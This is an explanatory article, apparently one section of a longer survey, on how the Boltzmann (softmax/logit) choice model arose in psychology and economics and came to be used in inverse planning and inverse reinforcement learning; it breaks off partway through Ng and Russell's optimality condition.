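# How Boltzmann rationality became the standard model of human choice in reward learning

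## The Boltzmann choice model and where it came from

Boltzmann rationality is a mathematical model of choice in which a person picks better options more often than worse ones but doesn't always pick the best. The probability of each option grows exponentially with its value to the person. Machine-learning researchers also call the model noisy rationality or the softmax choice rule, and economists call it the logit. Its name comes from the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which gives the probability that a system at a fixed temperature is in a state of a given energy. Since the mid-2000s, Boltzmann rationality has been the usual model of human behaviour in reward learning, the part of AI research that tries to infer what people want from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task, mostly relies on it. So does reinforcement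 learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to score well on a reward model, a neural network fitted to human judgments.

Reward here means a number for how much a person values an outcome. An observer can see only the person's behaviour, so to infer the reward they must assume a rule for how people act on what they want. Different rules can lead to different inferred rewards from the same behaviour. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who crosses a city by taxi when a friend's bicycle would have been faster. An observer who assumes that people always take the best available option will conclude that this person likes sitting in taxis. But if people fall back on familiar routines and never think of the bicycle, the ride isn't evidence that they like taxis.

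Collecting more behaviour does not remove the difficulty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists among the standing problems of IRL that demonstrations generally do not determine a reward robustly. Economists encountered the same problem earlier and called it identification, meaning whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would have produced the same observations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls it the defining challenge of econometrics.

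### The formula

Suppose a person faces a choice set, the options she is assumed to be choosing among, and option i has reward rᵢ. The softmax rule gives option i the probability

P(i) = exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole choice set. The sum is the partition function, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one. The number β is the rationality coefficient. It sets how sharply choices favour better options.

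If three options have rewards 0, 1 and 2, their exponentials at β = 1 are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. These sum to 11.107, and dividing each by the sum gives the middle row of the table.

| β | reward 0 | reward 1 | reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.950 |

At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β goes to infinity, the probability that she takes the best option approaches 1, so perfect rationality is a limiting case of the rule.

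Adding 10 to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged because the common factor cancels, so choices can reveal only differences in reward. Doubling every reward and halving β also leaves them unchanged, so the unit of reward is arbitrary unless something outside the choices fixes it. Flipping the signs of both β and the rewards has no effect either, so a person who wants something and usually gets it behaves the same as a person who wants the opposite and usually chooses badly. Researchers rule out the second interpretation by assuming that β is positive.

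When decisions unfold over time, an action can affect later rewards as well as the immediate one. The common version, which Cundy and Filan use as their starting point, therefore replaces reward with the Q-value, the total future reward a person can expect from taking an action in a given state and then following a given policy. Another version scores whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and is justified separately, by the principle of maximum entropy.

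### Two options

Much of reward learning asks people to compare only two things. Let Δ = r₁ − r₂ be the difference in reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(βr₁) gives

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through one half at Δ = 0. A function that turns a reward difference into a probability of preference is called a link function. At β = 1, the probability of preferring the higher-reward option is 73% when Δ = 1 and 88% when Δ = 2.

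To learn rewards from comparisons, a researcher looks for the values that make the recorded answers most probable, which amounts to minimising the negative logarithm of their probability. For one comparison in which the person preferred option 1, this loss is

L(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−βΔ))

and its derivative with respect to Δ is

dL/dΔ = −β(1 − P)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the answer the person actually made. The derivative has a simple reading. If the current rewards already made the answer likely, 1 − P is small and learning barely changes them. With β = 1 and Δ = 2 the derivative is −0.12. If the person chose the option that had looked worse by 2, it is −0.88, and training pushes the two rewards hard in the other direction. The push never exceeds β in size, however surprising the answer, so one absurd judgment cannot swamp the rest in a single step.

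Four properties of this rule are relevant to why it spread. The first three follow from the formula, and the fourth is a fact about people.

Tractability means that the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices under given rewards, can be computed. For two options, this takes one exponential and one logarithm. The partition function has a term for every option, so computing it can become impractical when there are many options. For example, a walk of 20 steps with four possible moves at each step has about 1.1 trillion possible paths.

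A differentiable loss has a derivative with respect to the rewards, so a computer can improve its guess at them by following the slope. A model of perfect rationality doesn't allow this, because if people always choose the better option, each answer has probability 1 or 0 and the slope is zero wherever it exists. A single inconsistent answer also gives the whole data set a probability of zero.

Every local minimum of a convex loss is a global one, so a search that keeps reducing the loss cannot get stuck at a worse minimum. The second derivative of the two-option loss is β²P(1 − P), which is always positive, so the loss is convex in Δ and hence in the reward values. It is also convex in a model's parameters when reward is linear in them, as when a route's reward is a weighted sum of its length, tolls and hills. Convexity is no longer guaranteed if a neural network computes the reward, or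 if the researcher fits the rewards and β together, since the two multiply each other.

Empirical fit is how well the assumed probabilities match what people choose when their reward is known or separately measured. The loss alone cannot establish it, because the reward difference can be adjusted to match a single choice rate. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, a reward difference of 1 at β = 1 reproduces that rate, but other differences would have reproduced 60% or 95% just as well. A test needs either an outside measure of reward, such as money, or several comparisons that the same rewards must explain.

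### From handwriting to highways

The idea of choice as value plus noise is older than the softmax, and it began with a different curve. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that one observer, comparing the same two specimens on different days, does not always give the same answer. He supposed that the observer's reaction to each specimen fluctuates, and that the observer judges better whichever specimen happens to produce the stronger reaction. With normally distributed fluctuations this gives

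S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the two specimens, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the reactions to them, and ρ is the correlation between those reactions. x₁₂ is the value in a table of the normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of judgments in favour of specimen 1.

Thurstone denied that normality was an assumption, at least for a single observer. He defined the psychological scale as whatever spacing makes the reactions normal. But he saw that this definition could fail, because a spacing that makes the reactions to one specimen normal ought to do the same for its neighbours. He wrote that replacing the normal distribution with a rectangular one led to gross discrepancies with experimental data. He said that he had no proof for the normal curve and adopted it because its scale values agreed closely with the data. Thurstone therefore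 did claim that the earliest ancestor of the model fit the data, though he documented this loosely.

Thurstone was already simplifying the theory to make the calculations manageable. If every pair of specimens has its own correlation, there are always more unknowns than equations. He therefore fixed ρ at one value for the whole series, which makes the problem solvable with five or more specimens (five give nine unknowns and ten equations), but he still judged the labour for a large series "almost prohibitive". He then assumed zero correlation, then nearly equal spreads, and finally exactly equal spreads. In this last version, a specimen one unit above another is preferred 76% of the time. Thurstone recommended this version only for coarse work.

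The simplification ignores correlation between specimens, which can change how often the better one is chosen. Suppose two specimens have average values half a unit apart, each with a spread of 1. With no correlation, the better one is chosen 64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, as when the specimens are so alike that a judge's generous mood raises both values together, it is chosen 87% of the time. Similar things are therefore easier to tell apart than their values alone would suggest, and a model with one fixed noise level for every pair can't capture this.

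The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic counterpart in 1952. They gave each item a positive strength π and set the chance of preferring item 1 to item 2 at π₁/(π₁ + π₂). Writing π as exp(βr) turns this into the two-option softmax, which is why reward-learning papers call it the Bradley–Terry model. The model implies that odds multiply, which can be tested. If people prefer A to B at odds of 2.72 to 1, and B to C at the same odds, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C at 7.39 to 1, or 88% of the time. *Debreu's Choice Model* (Blavatskyy, 2024) draws on a theorem showing that the converse also holds. Pairwise probabilities take the Bradley–Terry form if and only if, for every three items A, B and C, multiplying the probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A gives the same result as multiplying the probabilities of the three reverse preferences.

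In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula for choice sets of any size, without mentioning noise. He assumed that the relative odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when further options become available, an axiom now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Let v(i) be the odds of choosing i over some fixed option. By the axiom, these odds are the same in every choice set, so the odds of i over j are always v(i)/v(j). Since the probabilities add to one, the probability of i is v(i) divided by the sum of v over the available options.

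The axiom does not require v to be an exponential function of reward. If the researcher infers reward from the choices themselves, writing v as exp(βr) adds no assumption, because any positive v is the exponential of some number, which can be called βr. If reward is measured separately, in dollars for example, the exponential is a further claim about people that Luce's argument does not support.

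According to a Decision Science News account of his work, Luce meant the axiom as a simple theory whose failures would show which part needed elaboration, and he deliberately left out item similarity and context. He did not present it as a discovery about behaviour. In 1977 he thought that one reason people still used it was its appeal as a norm of rational choice, which is a respectable reason to use an axiom but doesn't show that it describes how people choose.

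The economist Daniel McFadden turned the formula into a working tool. In Access Magazine he recalled drawing on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to find a practical way of putting their ideas into empirical models. The practical problem was how highway planners select routes, and by 1965 he had written a program to estimate the model. His best-known statement of it appeared in 1974. Two years later McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, surveyed the field and set out the result that joins Thurstone's approach to Luce's: if each option's value carries independent noise from one common distribution, Luce's formula follows if and only if that distribution is the one now usually called the Gumbel. (McFadden called it the Weibull.)

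One direction of the proof is short. Let a person add a random term εᵢ to each βrᵢ and take the option with the highest total. The Gumbel distribution gives a probability of exp(−e^(−x)) that a term falls below x. If option i draws the term t, it beats option j whenever εⱼ is below t + β(rᵢ − rⱼ). The chance of beating every rival is the product of such probabilities, and because each one is an exponential, the product collapses into a single exponential of a sum:

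exp(−e^(−t) Σ exp(β(rⱼ − rᵢ))), with j running over the rivals of i

Averaging this over all values of t gives the softmax, 1/Σⱼ exp(β(rⱼ − rᵢ)), where the sum now includes i. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β in units of reward, so a high β means little noise. The noise distribution is unique only if choice sets of three or more options are considered, because other distributions give the same probabilities for pairs.

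The noise in the model can be interpreted in several ways. For Thurstone, it was variation in one observer's responses from one occasion to the next. McFadden pointed out that the same mathematics describes a population in which each person has fixed tastes and always picks the best option, but tastes differ between people in ways the economist cannot see. On that reading nobody makes a mistake, and a low β means that the economist can't observe much of what determines people's choices. In reward learning, a low β usually means that a person's choices fall far short of perfect. The formula alone doesn't show which reading is right.

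### Why economists preferred the logit

The natural alternative was the multinomial probit, which extends Thurstone's normal noise to many options and allows the noise on different options to be correlated. McFadden describes the two-option version, binary probit, as a practical model with sound theoretical credentials. With more than two options, however, the choice probabilities do not simplify to a closed formula as they do with Gumbel noise. Each one is a nested integral that gains a level with every added option. McFadden reported that computing it numerically was easy for three options, demanding for four or five and impractical beyond that. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood adds to the computation because it means trying many parameter values, each of which requires new integrals for the observed choice situations.

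Computing logit probabilities takes only exponentials and a division. McFadden also noted that the log-likelihood is strictly concave in the parameters, so its negative is strictly convex, and that the matrix of second derivatives does not depend on which options people chose. These properties made efficient programs possible, and he listed five already in circulation. He considered replacing the exponential with another increasing function but saw little point, since the new model would still have Luce's independence property and might lose concavity, which would mean considerably more computation.

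He attributed the logit's appeal to its computational advantages and its consistency with a theory of consumers who maximise utility. Neither is evidence that the logit predicts choices better than the probit, and in the same survey he remarked that the formula could be used, or "misused", with no reference to a theory of choice. In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise and Hausman (1978) described the logit as the most widely used method for choices among several alternatives and extremely attractive for its computational simplicity, but they called its independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". Their own model restored the correlation that Thurstone had included in his 1927 equation and then set to zero to save labour.

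### The red bus and the blue bus

The softmax satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives because the odds of i over j are exp(β(rᵢ − rⱼ)), which don't depend on any other option. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to this property in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Blavatskyy notes that Debreu's own example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony available under two different conductors, although the version usually told today is about commuting.

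A commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a blue bus, so she chooses each with probability 1/2. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its color. The softmax gives three options of equal reward a probability of 1/3 each, so adding the red bus lowers the probability that she drives from 1/2 to 1/3. Intuitively, she should still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

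The problem comes from assuming that the noise in each option's value is independent, not from using the Gumbel distribution. If three equally good options get independent noise from any single distribution, normal or otherwise, then by symmetry each is chosen a third of the time. But someone who is in the mood for a blue bus this morning is in the mood for a red one too, so the noise for the two buses is correlated. McFadden used an example with two bicycles and a pony to make the general point that a model will have this problem if it considers only the average value of each option and ignores how similar the options are.

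Reward learning infers values from choices, so the error appears in the inferred values. If an observer records the sensible shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and fits a softmax with β = 1, she will conclude that driving is worth 0.69 more than either bus. Had she observed the same commuter before the red bus arrived, she would have concluded that driving and the bus were worth the same. The inferred reward depends on how many near-duplicates the choice set contains, and there may be a great many when the options are the possible routes across a map or the possible replies to a question. A single pairwise comparison has no third option, so Debreu's example cannot arise within it, but similarity still affects how consistently one option is chosen over the other, as in Thurstone's equation.

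Debreu objected to the Boltzmann model because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but later work has sometimes misstated his objection. When Cundy and Filan described the model in 2018, they wrote that it violates this principle, which they credited to Debreu.

Economists responded to Debreu by accounting for similarity between options while keeping as much of the logit as they could. Nested logit, developed in the 1970s in research on travel and on where people choose to live, sorts the options into groups. The commuter chooses between car and bus, and then between buses. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how distinct the options within a group are. If the car and two buses are all equally good, the total bus share is 2^λ/(1 + 2^λ). At λ = 1 this is 2/3, the same as under plain softmax. At λ = 0.5 it is 0.59, and as λ approaches 0 it falls toward 1/2, the common-sense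 answer. The probabilities stay in closed form, but the researcher has to decide in advance which options belong together.

Mixed logit lets tastes vary from person to person. Suppose half of all commuters value the car 3 units above a bus, the other half value a bus 3 units above the car, and each person follows the softmax with β = 1. With one bus on the road, half the population drives. Adding a second, identical bus lowers the driving share only to 0.47, because most people strongly prefer one mode or the other. If the population obeyed Luce's axiom, as each individual in it does, the share would fall to 1/3. McFadden and the economist Kenneth Train later showed that mixtures of this kind can approximate any well-behaved model of noisy utility maximisation as closely as one likes. But computing the choice probabilities requires averaging over all possible tastes, an integral of the kind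 that the logit had allowed economists to avoid, and the likelihood is no longer guaranteed to be concave. In 1976 McFadden thought direct calculation practical only when few tastes varied, and the series approximations he had seen converged too slowly to be useful.

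## Inverse planning in cognitive science, 2005 onwards

Economists used the logit to predict travellers' choices. In 2005 three cognitive scientists at MIT, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, used the same formula to describe what an observer expects other people to do. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, they wanted to explain how people infer someone's goal from a few movements. They started from a principle that philosophers and developmental psychologists had stated only in words: agents act to get what they want as efficiently as they can, given what they believe. This principle gives an observer a model of how goals lead to actions. Baker and colleagues proposed that the observer uses Bayes' rule to invert this model and infer goals from actions, and they called this inverse planning.

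Some of the evidence for the principle came from infants. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues had shown infants animations in which a coloured circle jumped over an obstacle to reach another object. They then moved the obstacle out of the way. The infants looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight, and psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. Other infants, who had first watched the same jumps with no obstacle in the way, looked equally long at both paths.

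Gergely and Csibra described the infants' reasoning as something close to deduction. Baker and colleagues thought this too simple, because many goals are consistent with the same behaviour and observers should grow more confident as they see more of it. They showed sixteen adults an animated mouse running to a piece of cheese from different starting points. In one condition the mouse always passed through the same unmarked spot. After one run, observers still expected it to go straight to the cheese next time, but with each further run they became more confident that it would go through the spot again. A model of such graded judgments needs a probability for every action under every goal, which Baker and colleagues calculated with the softmax.

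### A "soft" principle of rationality

The 2005 rule for how an agent moves is

P(a | s, g, w) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

where a is the action, s is where the agent is, g is its goal and w is the layout of the environment. Q is the expected value of the place the action leads to, minus the cost of the action. In the maze that Baker and colleagues used, a move costs its length, standing still costs 1, and the value of a place is minus the expected cost of getting from there to the goal. They computed that expected cost on the assumption that the agent keeps following the same noisy rule, so the modelled agent allows for its own later wandering when it plans.

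Baker and colleagues justified the rule in one sentence, saying that it makes the principle of rationality "soft", which leaves room for imperfect planning and for detours that the observer can't explain. This is a reason to let agents make mistakes, but it doesn't favour the exponential form over any other rule that makes better actions more likely. They cited no source for that form.

Two years later, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) came closer to a justification in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*. They called the rule a "Boltzmann policy" and hypothesised that people's intuitive theory of planning approximates the models of decision making that economists and psychologists had proposed. On this view, a model of how observers interpret other people's actions should use the softmax because it roughly describes how those people choose. But McFadden had recommended the logit largely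 because it was easy to compute, so economists' use of it was weak evidence that it described how people choose.

### How an observer infers a goal

Suppose a walker stands in a corridor with goal A at one end and goal B at the other, and an observer thinks she is equally likely to want either. She can step towards A or towards B. If she wants A, a step towards A has a Q-value 2 higher than a step towards B, and if she wants B, its Q-value is 2 lower. With β = 1, she steps towards A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.881 if she wants A and 0.119 if she wants B.

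Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the observed steps under that goal, then rescales so the results add to one. After one step towards A, the probability of A is 0.881/(0.881 + 0.119) = 0.881. After two steps, it is 0.881²/(0.881² + 0.119²) = 0.982.

| Steps observed | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | Strictly optimal walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One towards A | 0.731 | 0.881 | 1 |
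| Two towards A | 0.881 | 0.982 | 1 |
| One each way | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

In this example, every step towards A adds 2β to the logarithm of the odds on A, and every step towards B subtracts the same amount. The coefficient β therefore sets how much the observer learns from each step. The last column shows why inverse planning needs some noise. A strictly optimal walker never steps away from the goal, so a path with a step each way has probability zero under both goals. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, and the observer can conclude nothing about the goal of someone who turned round.

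The softmax isn't the only rule that avoids this. A walker who slips and goes the wrong way 11.9% of the time, no matter how much worse that way is, would produce every number in the β = 1 column. The two rules give different probabilities when there are more than two actions and some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the best action beats a second by 1 and a third by 4. At β = 1 the softmax gives the three actions probabilities of 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013, so the small mistake is about twenty times as common as the large one. A walker with the same overall error rate who slips at random would make each mistake 13.9% of the time. A researcher would need to test cases like this to find out which rule observers have in mind.

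### Aliens in mazes

In the best-known test of inverse planning, *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) asked which kinds of goal people attribute to an agent. Participants watched small circles, described to them as intelligent aliens, move through a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. The grid contained three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall, which in some animations had a gap.

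In Experiment 1, the animation paused partway and participants rated how likely each goal was. Sixteen people judged 99 stimuli. In Experiment 2, another sixteen saw a longer path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point on the path. In Experiment 3, 23 people saw one or more complete paths to a single goal and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place.

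Baker and colleagues compared four models. M1 assumes that the agent has one fixed goal. M2 allows the goal to change, with some probability, after each move. M3 allows a subgoal, such as stopping at the shops on the way home. The heuristic H uses only the latest move and assumes the goal is whatever the agent just moved towards. The table gives each model's average correlation with people's judgments (1 would be a perfect linear match), calculated with a procedure that guards against favouring a model for having extra parameters.

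| Judgment | M1, single goal | M2, changing goal | M3, subgoal | H, latest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal (Experiment 1) | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal (Experiment 2) | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Future route (Experiment 3) | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

M2 matched people's ratings best in Experiment 1 with β = 2.0 and a goal-change rate of 0.25. Its lead over H is small because the models' predictions differ much on only a few paths. In one of these, the alien walks around the wall although it could have gone through the gap. The gap would have been the quicker way to B, so people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. H gave the two about equal probability because the latest move was ambiguous. When the alien then turned towards B, people switched to B at once, as M2 did, while M1 still gave A the higher probability because of the earlier steps.

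In Experiment 3, only M3 predicted people's judgments well. People inferred a subgoal when the detour was long, and were more confident when paths from several starting points turned at the same square. M1 always predicted the direct route. M2 and H, which Baker and colleagues had to extend for this task, explained past detours as changes of goal and so predicted more detours.

### What the maze experiments left untested

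These high correlations are good evidence that people reason about goals by considering what an efficient agent would have done. They are much weaker evidence for the softmax, because all four models use it. Even H uses it, since Baker and colleagues built H as the version of M2 in which the goal can change freely after every move, and they fitted its β as they did for the other models. The models differ in their assumptions about goals, so M2 fitting better than M1 is evidence that people allow for changing goals. Baker and colleagues did not test a rule with a fixed rate of slips, which would also have explained why longer detours suggest a subgoal, because a longer detour takes more slips.

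The 2007 paper contains further evidence that such data are not very sensitive to the choice rule. Baker and colleagues tried six values of β between 0.25 and 4 on an earlier version of the first two experiments. When people judged the current goal, the single-goal model's correlation with their ratings stayed between 0.78 and 0.83, and the correlation for a changing-goal model with a change rate of 0.25 stayed between 0.92 and 0.98. If making the curve sixteen times sharper changes the fit this little, a modest change in its shape would probably be hard to detect. The assumption about goals mattered far more than β. When people judged an earlier goal, the single-goal model's correlation never exceeded 0.60, while the best changing-goal model reached 0.95.

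The fitted values of β in 2009 also varied widely. M2's best value was 2.0 in Experiment 1 and 0.5 in Experiment 2, and M3's was 5 in Experiment 3. If a straight step costs 1, a move one step worse than the best is 61% as likely as the best at β = 0.5, and less than 1% as likely at β = 5. Baker and colleagues explained the low value in Experiment 2 by noting that they had told participants that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go, and that judging an earlier goal may be harder. They attributed the higher value in Experiment 3 to its less erratic paths.

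The best value of β also depended on the model of goals. In Experiment 1, the single-goal model did best at β = 0.5, because it could treat a change of direction only as noise, while the models with richer goals did best at 2.0 or 2.5. A low β can therefore mean that the researcher's list of possible goals is too short, much as McFadden's noise could represent tastes that the economist can't see.

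A larger limit for reward learning is that the ratings show what observers think agents do, and observers can be wrong. The researchers drew the paths themselves and no participant walked through a maze, so the experiments did not test how people actually act. Reward learning needs a rule for that. If the softmax describes only what observers expect, a system that relies on it can make the same mistakes they do.

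In 2009, Baker and colleagues listed among their assumptions that agents choose actions probabilistically according to expected value, and wrote that future research should test this. They thought people might be near-optimal at finding their way around a room, but also raised the possibility that our mental models of other people are simpler than the people themselves, as our intuitive physics is simpler than real physics. To find out whether people understand others through a theory or by simulating them, they suggested measuring how observers themselves plan in a setting and checking whether this predicts how they interpret others there. The planning measurements would also have provided data on how people choose their own actions. Tests of those choices became a separate line of research.

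### Helpers, planners and food trucks

Later work applied the softmax to new problems without testing it. In 2009 Ullman, Baker and colleagues published *Help or Hinder*, which modelled how people recognise that one agent is helping or obstructing another. A helper's reward is the other agent's expected reward multiplied by a positive number, minus the cost of the helper's own actions. For a hinderer the number is negative. Both choose actions by a softmax over Q-values. These Q-values assume optimal play from the next step on, whereas those in the 2005 version assumed that choices would stay noisy.

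Twenty adults judged 96 clips of a large and a small agent in a maze. The inverse planning model's correlation with their judgments was 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. A rival model that used ten visual cues, such as distances and changes in speed, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.66. The cue model was slightly better at recognising simple goals such as reaching a flower, but it generalised badly. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to scenes without a movable boulder and tested it on scenes with one, its correlation fell to 0.42. Again, the comparison supported planning over surface cues but did not test the exponential choice rule. Ullman and colleagues set β to 2, citing the 2005 paper, which doesn't report a value for β.

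In a 2010 paper, Miquel Ramírez and Héctor Geffner brought the idea to plan recognition, the branch of AI that infers a plan from observed actions. Computing a Q-value for every action in every state is slow in large problems, so they instead used an ordinary planning program to find, for each candidate goal, the lowest cost of a plan that fits the observed actions and the lowest cost of a plan that doesn't. The probability of the observations given the goal is then the logistic function of β times the amount by which the second cost exceeds the first. If the first cost is 10 and the second is 8, then at β = 1 the observations have a probability of 0.119 under that goal. Their method reduces the choice set to two options, so the partition function has only two terms.

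The most ambitious of the MIT studies modeled beliefs as well as desires. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people a student looking for lunch. He leaves his office, sees a Korean food truck, walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although none appears in the scene. The model infers this by computing what the student could see from each point, how he would update his beliefs, and which moves would then be worthwhile.

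The model's last step was still a softmax, with β fitted to the participants' judgments. Baker and colleagues now gave two reasons for it: rational agents may deviate from the ideal, and observers' inferences may be correspondingly weaker or more graded. Across 73 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with participants' judgments at 0.91 for what the student wanted and 0.78 for what he believed. In a second experiment, 176 people inferred where food carts were from the path of someone looking for one, and the correlation was again 0.91.

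Two of the three rival models were the full model with one part removed. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, and the other that walking took him no effort. Both kept the softmax. Neither could predict judgments of belief in the first experiment, where their correlations were −0.02 and 0.10. The third model mapped features of the movement directly onto judgments, without any planning. It matched the full model on beliefs, with a correlation of 0.77, but did worse on desires, at 0.62.

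Baker and colleagues also produced five other scenarios but left them out of the analysis because the behaviour was inconsistent with a rational agent. This restriction is reasonable in a study of how people explain sensible behaviour, but it made the test of their theory of noise easier, because such a theory has the most to explain when behaviour is clearly irrational.

Baker and colleagues ended by distinguishing observers from actors more sharply than they had in 2009. People might plan well for ancient problems such as walking to get food, and badly in the settings that behavioural economists study, but observers might still expect rationality in both. Baker and colleagues suggested that demonstrations of human irrationality are so striking because they contradict this intuitive theory. If so, the softmax could be a good model of what people expect of each other even in situations where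 it describes their behaviour poorly.

### Mistakes that aren't noise

Under the softmax, an agent may choose a worse action but still knows how good each action is. Many human mistakes happen differently. Someone who locks herself out didn't think of her keys, rather than weighing their value and then leaving them behind by chance. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, objected that most models in this tradition explained mistakes only as Boltzmann noise in actions and so missed mistaken plans and goals.

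Their alternative lets an agent make three kinds of mistake. It can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, for instance by misspelling a word it is trying to write. It can reach a dead end, because it plans only a limited number of steps ahead before acting and then planning again. And it occasionally carries out an action it did not intend, picked at random from the others available. These slips occur at the fixed rate described above and replace the softmax over actions. Alanqary and colleagues still used a Boltzmann distribution, but in planning. As the agent searches for a plan, it samples the next state to consider from that distribution, which favors states that seem to require less effort.

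The first experiment in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* used a maze in which coloured gems lay behind locked doors and each key worked only once. Twenty people watched 16 paths and said which gem the agent wanted. In one path, the agent uses a key on the first door on the way to the red gem without collecting the two other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the next door. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would fail. The bounded-planning model's inferences matched theirs.

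The Boltzmann model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could reach without keys, because the model computes values by looking ahead through every possible state. An agent that planned this way and wanted the red gem would know that spending the key there ruined its chances, so the move is very unlikely under that goal. The model therefore counts a failure of foresight as evidence of a different desire. Cundy and Filan's taxi rider, who never thought of the bicycle, presents a similar problem.

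In the second experiment, 32 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the agent intended "pear" but spelled "paer", people still took "pear" to be the goal. The Boltzmann model assigned a higher probability to "reap", because "paer" can be turned into "reap" in fewer moves.

Across all the stimuli in each experiment, the full model correlated best with people's judgments. But the Boltzmann model did slightly better on maze paths where the agent made only a few false steps. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, which surprised the authors. They suggested that an agent that had to undo only one or two moves looked much the same as one that had slipped. Boltzmann noise therefore seems adequate for small, quickly corrected errors, but it fails when an error lasts or changes what the agent is trying to make.

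Alanqary and colleagues put the softmax to a harder test than the earlier studies had, because they treated it as a competing model. But they designed the paths to contain particular mistakes, and their data were again observers' judgments of those paths, so the study still didn't test how people themselves act.

### Inverse planning since 2025

Recent models have kept the softmax even where they change what it applies to. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), an action's probability is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost is that of the best plan the agent could follow after taking the action, starting from where it believes it is. The paper justifies this formula by citation, as part of a planning model that follows "prior work on rational planning and inverse planning", whereas in 2005 the justification was a single sentence.

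*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which infers a person's intent from a few demonstrations, uses the rule twice under the heading "Boltzmann All The Way Down". One softmax models the person's choice of plan outline, and another models how closely their movements follow the optimal way of carrying it out, each with its own β. This partly answers the objection of Alanqary and colleagues, because a person in the model can choose a poor plan and carry it out well, or the reverse. The model still treats a poor plan as a noisy choice among plans that the person can rank from best to worst.

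*AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of which beliefs, goals and observations to include in the model of an agent for a given question, which researchers used to make by hand. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), the model that best captured people's judgments includes the usual physical effort and value of the goal, plus costs that depend on the relationship between two people. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) compared a model called GenEA with 60 people who watched an agent rearrange blocks and inferred its goals and actions. GenEA's correlation with their answers was 0.88, significantly higher than that of any alternative, including heuristics and a model based on task and motion planning.

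The largest change is in what researchers try to infer. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) tries to infer the parameters of an agent's limited planning, a central one being how far ahead it looks, whereas most inverse planning infers goals, beliefs or preferences. Two people who plan to different depths may behave identically in an easy maze, so the paper looks for environments that would reveal such limits. It cites earlier research showing that learning a reward function alone generally can't recover these parameters.

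## Inverse reinforcement learning, 2000 to 2010

While Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe were modelling how people interpret one another, engineers wanted machines to learn tasks by watching people do them. A favourite example was driving, in which a good driver balances speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify how they weighted these factors. Demonstrating good driving is easier than specifying the weights. A program that infers the weights from demonstrations, instead of copying the driver's movements, can also plan for traffic that no demonstration contained.

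The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. A policy gives, for each state, either a single action or a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for a good policy, and IRL works in the opposite direction.

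### The perfect demonstrator

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Let a₁ stand for whatever action the demonstrator takes in a state, and let V(s) be the future reward she can expect from state s, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. If reward depends only on the state, her policy is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every other action a,

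Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

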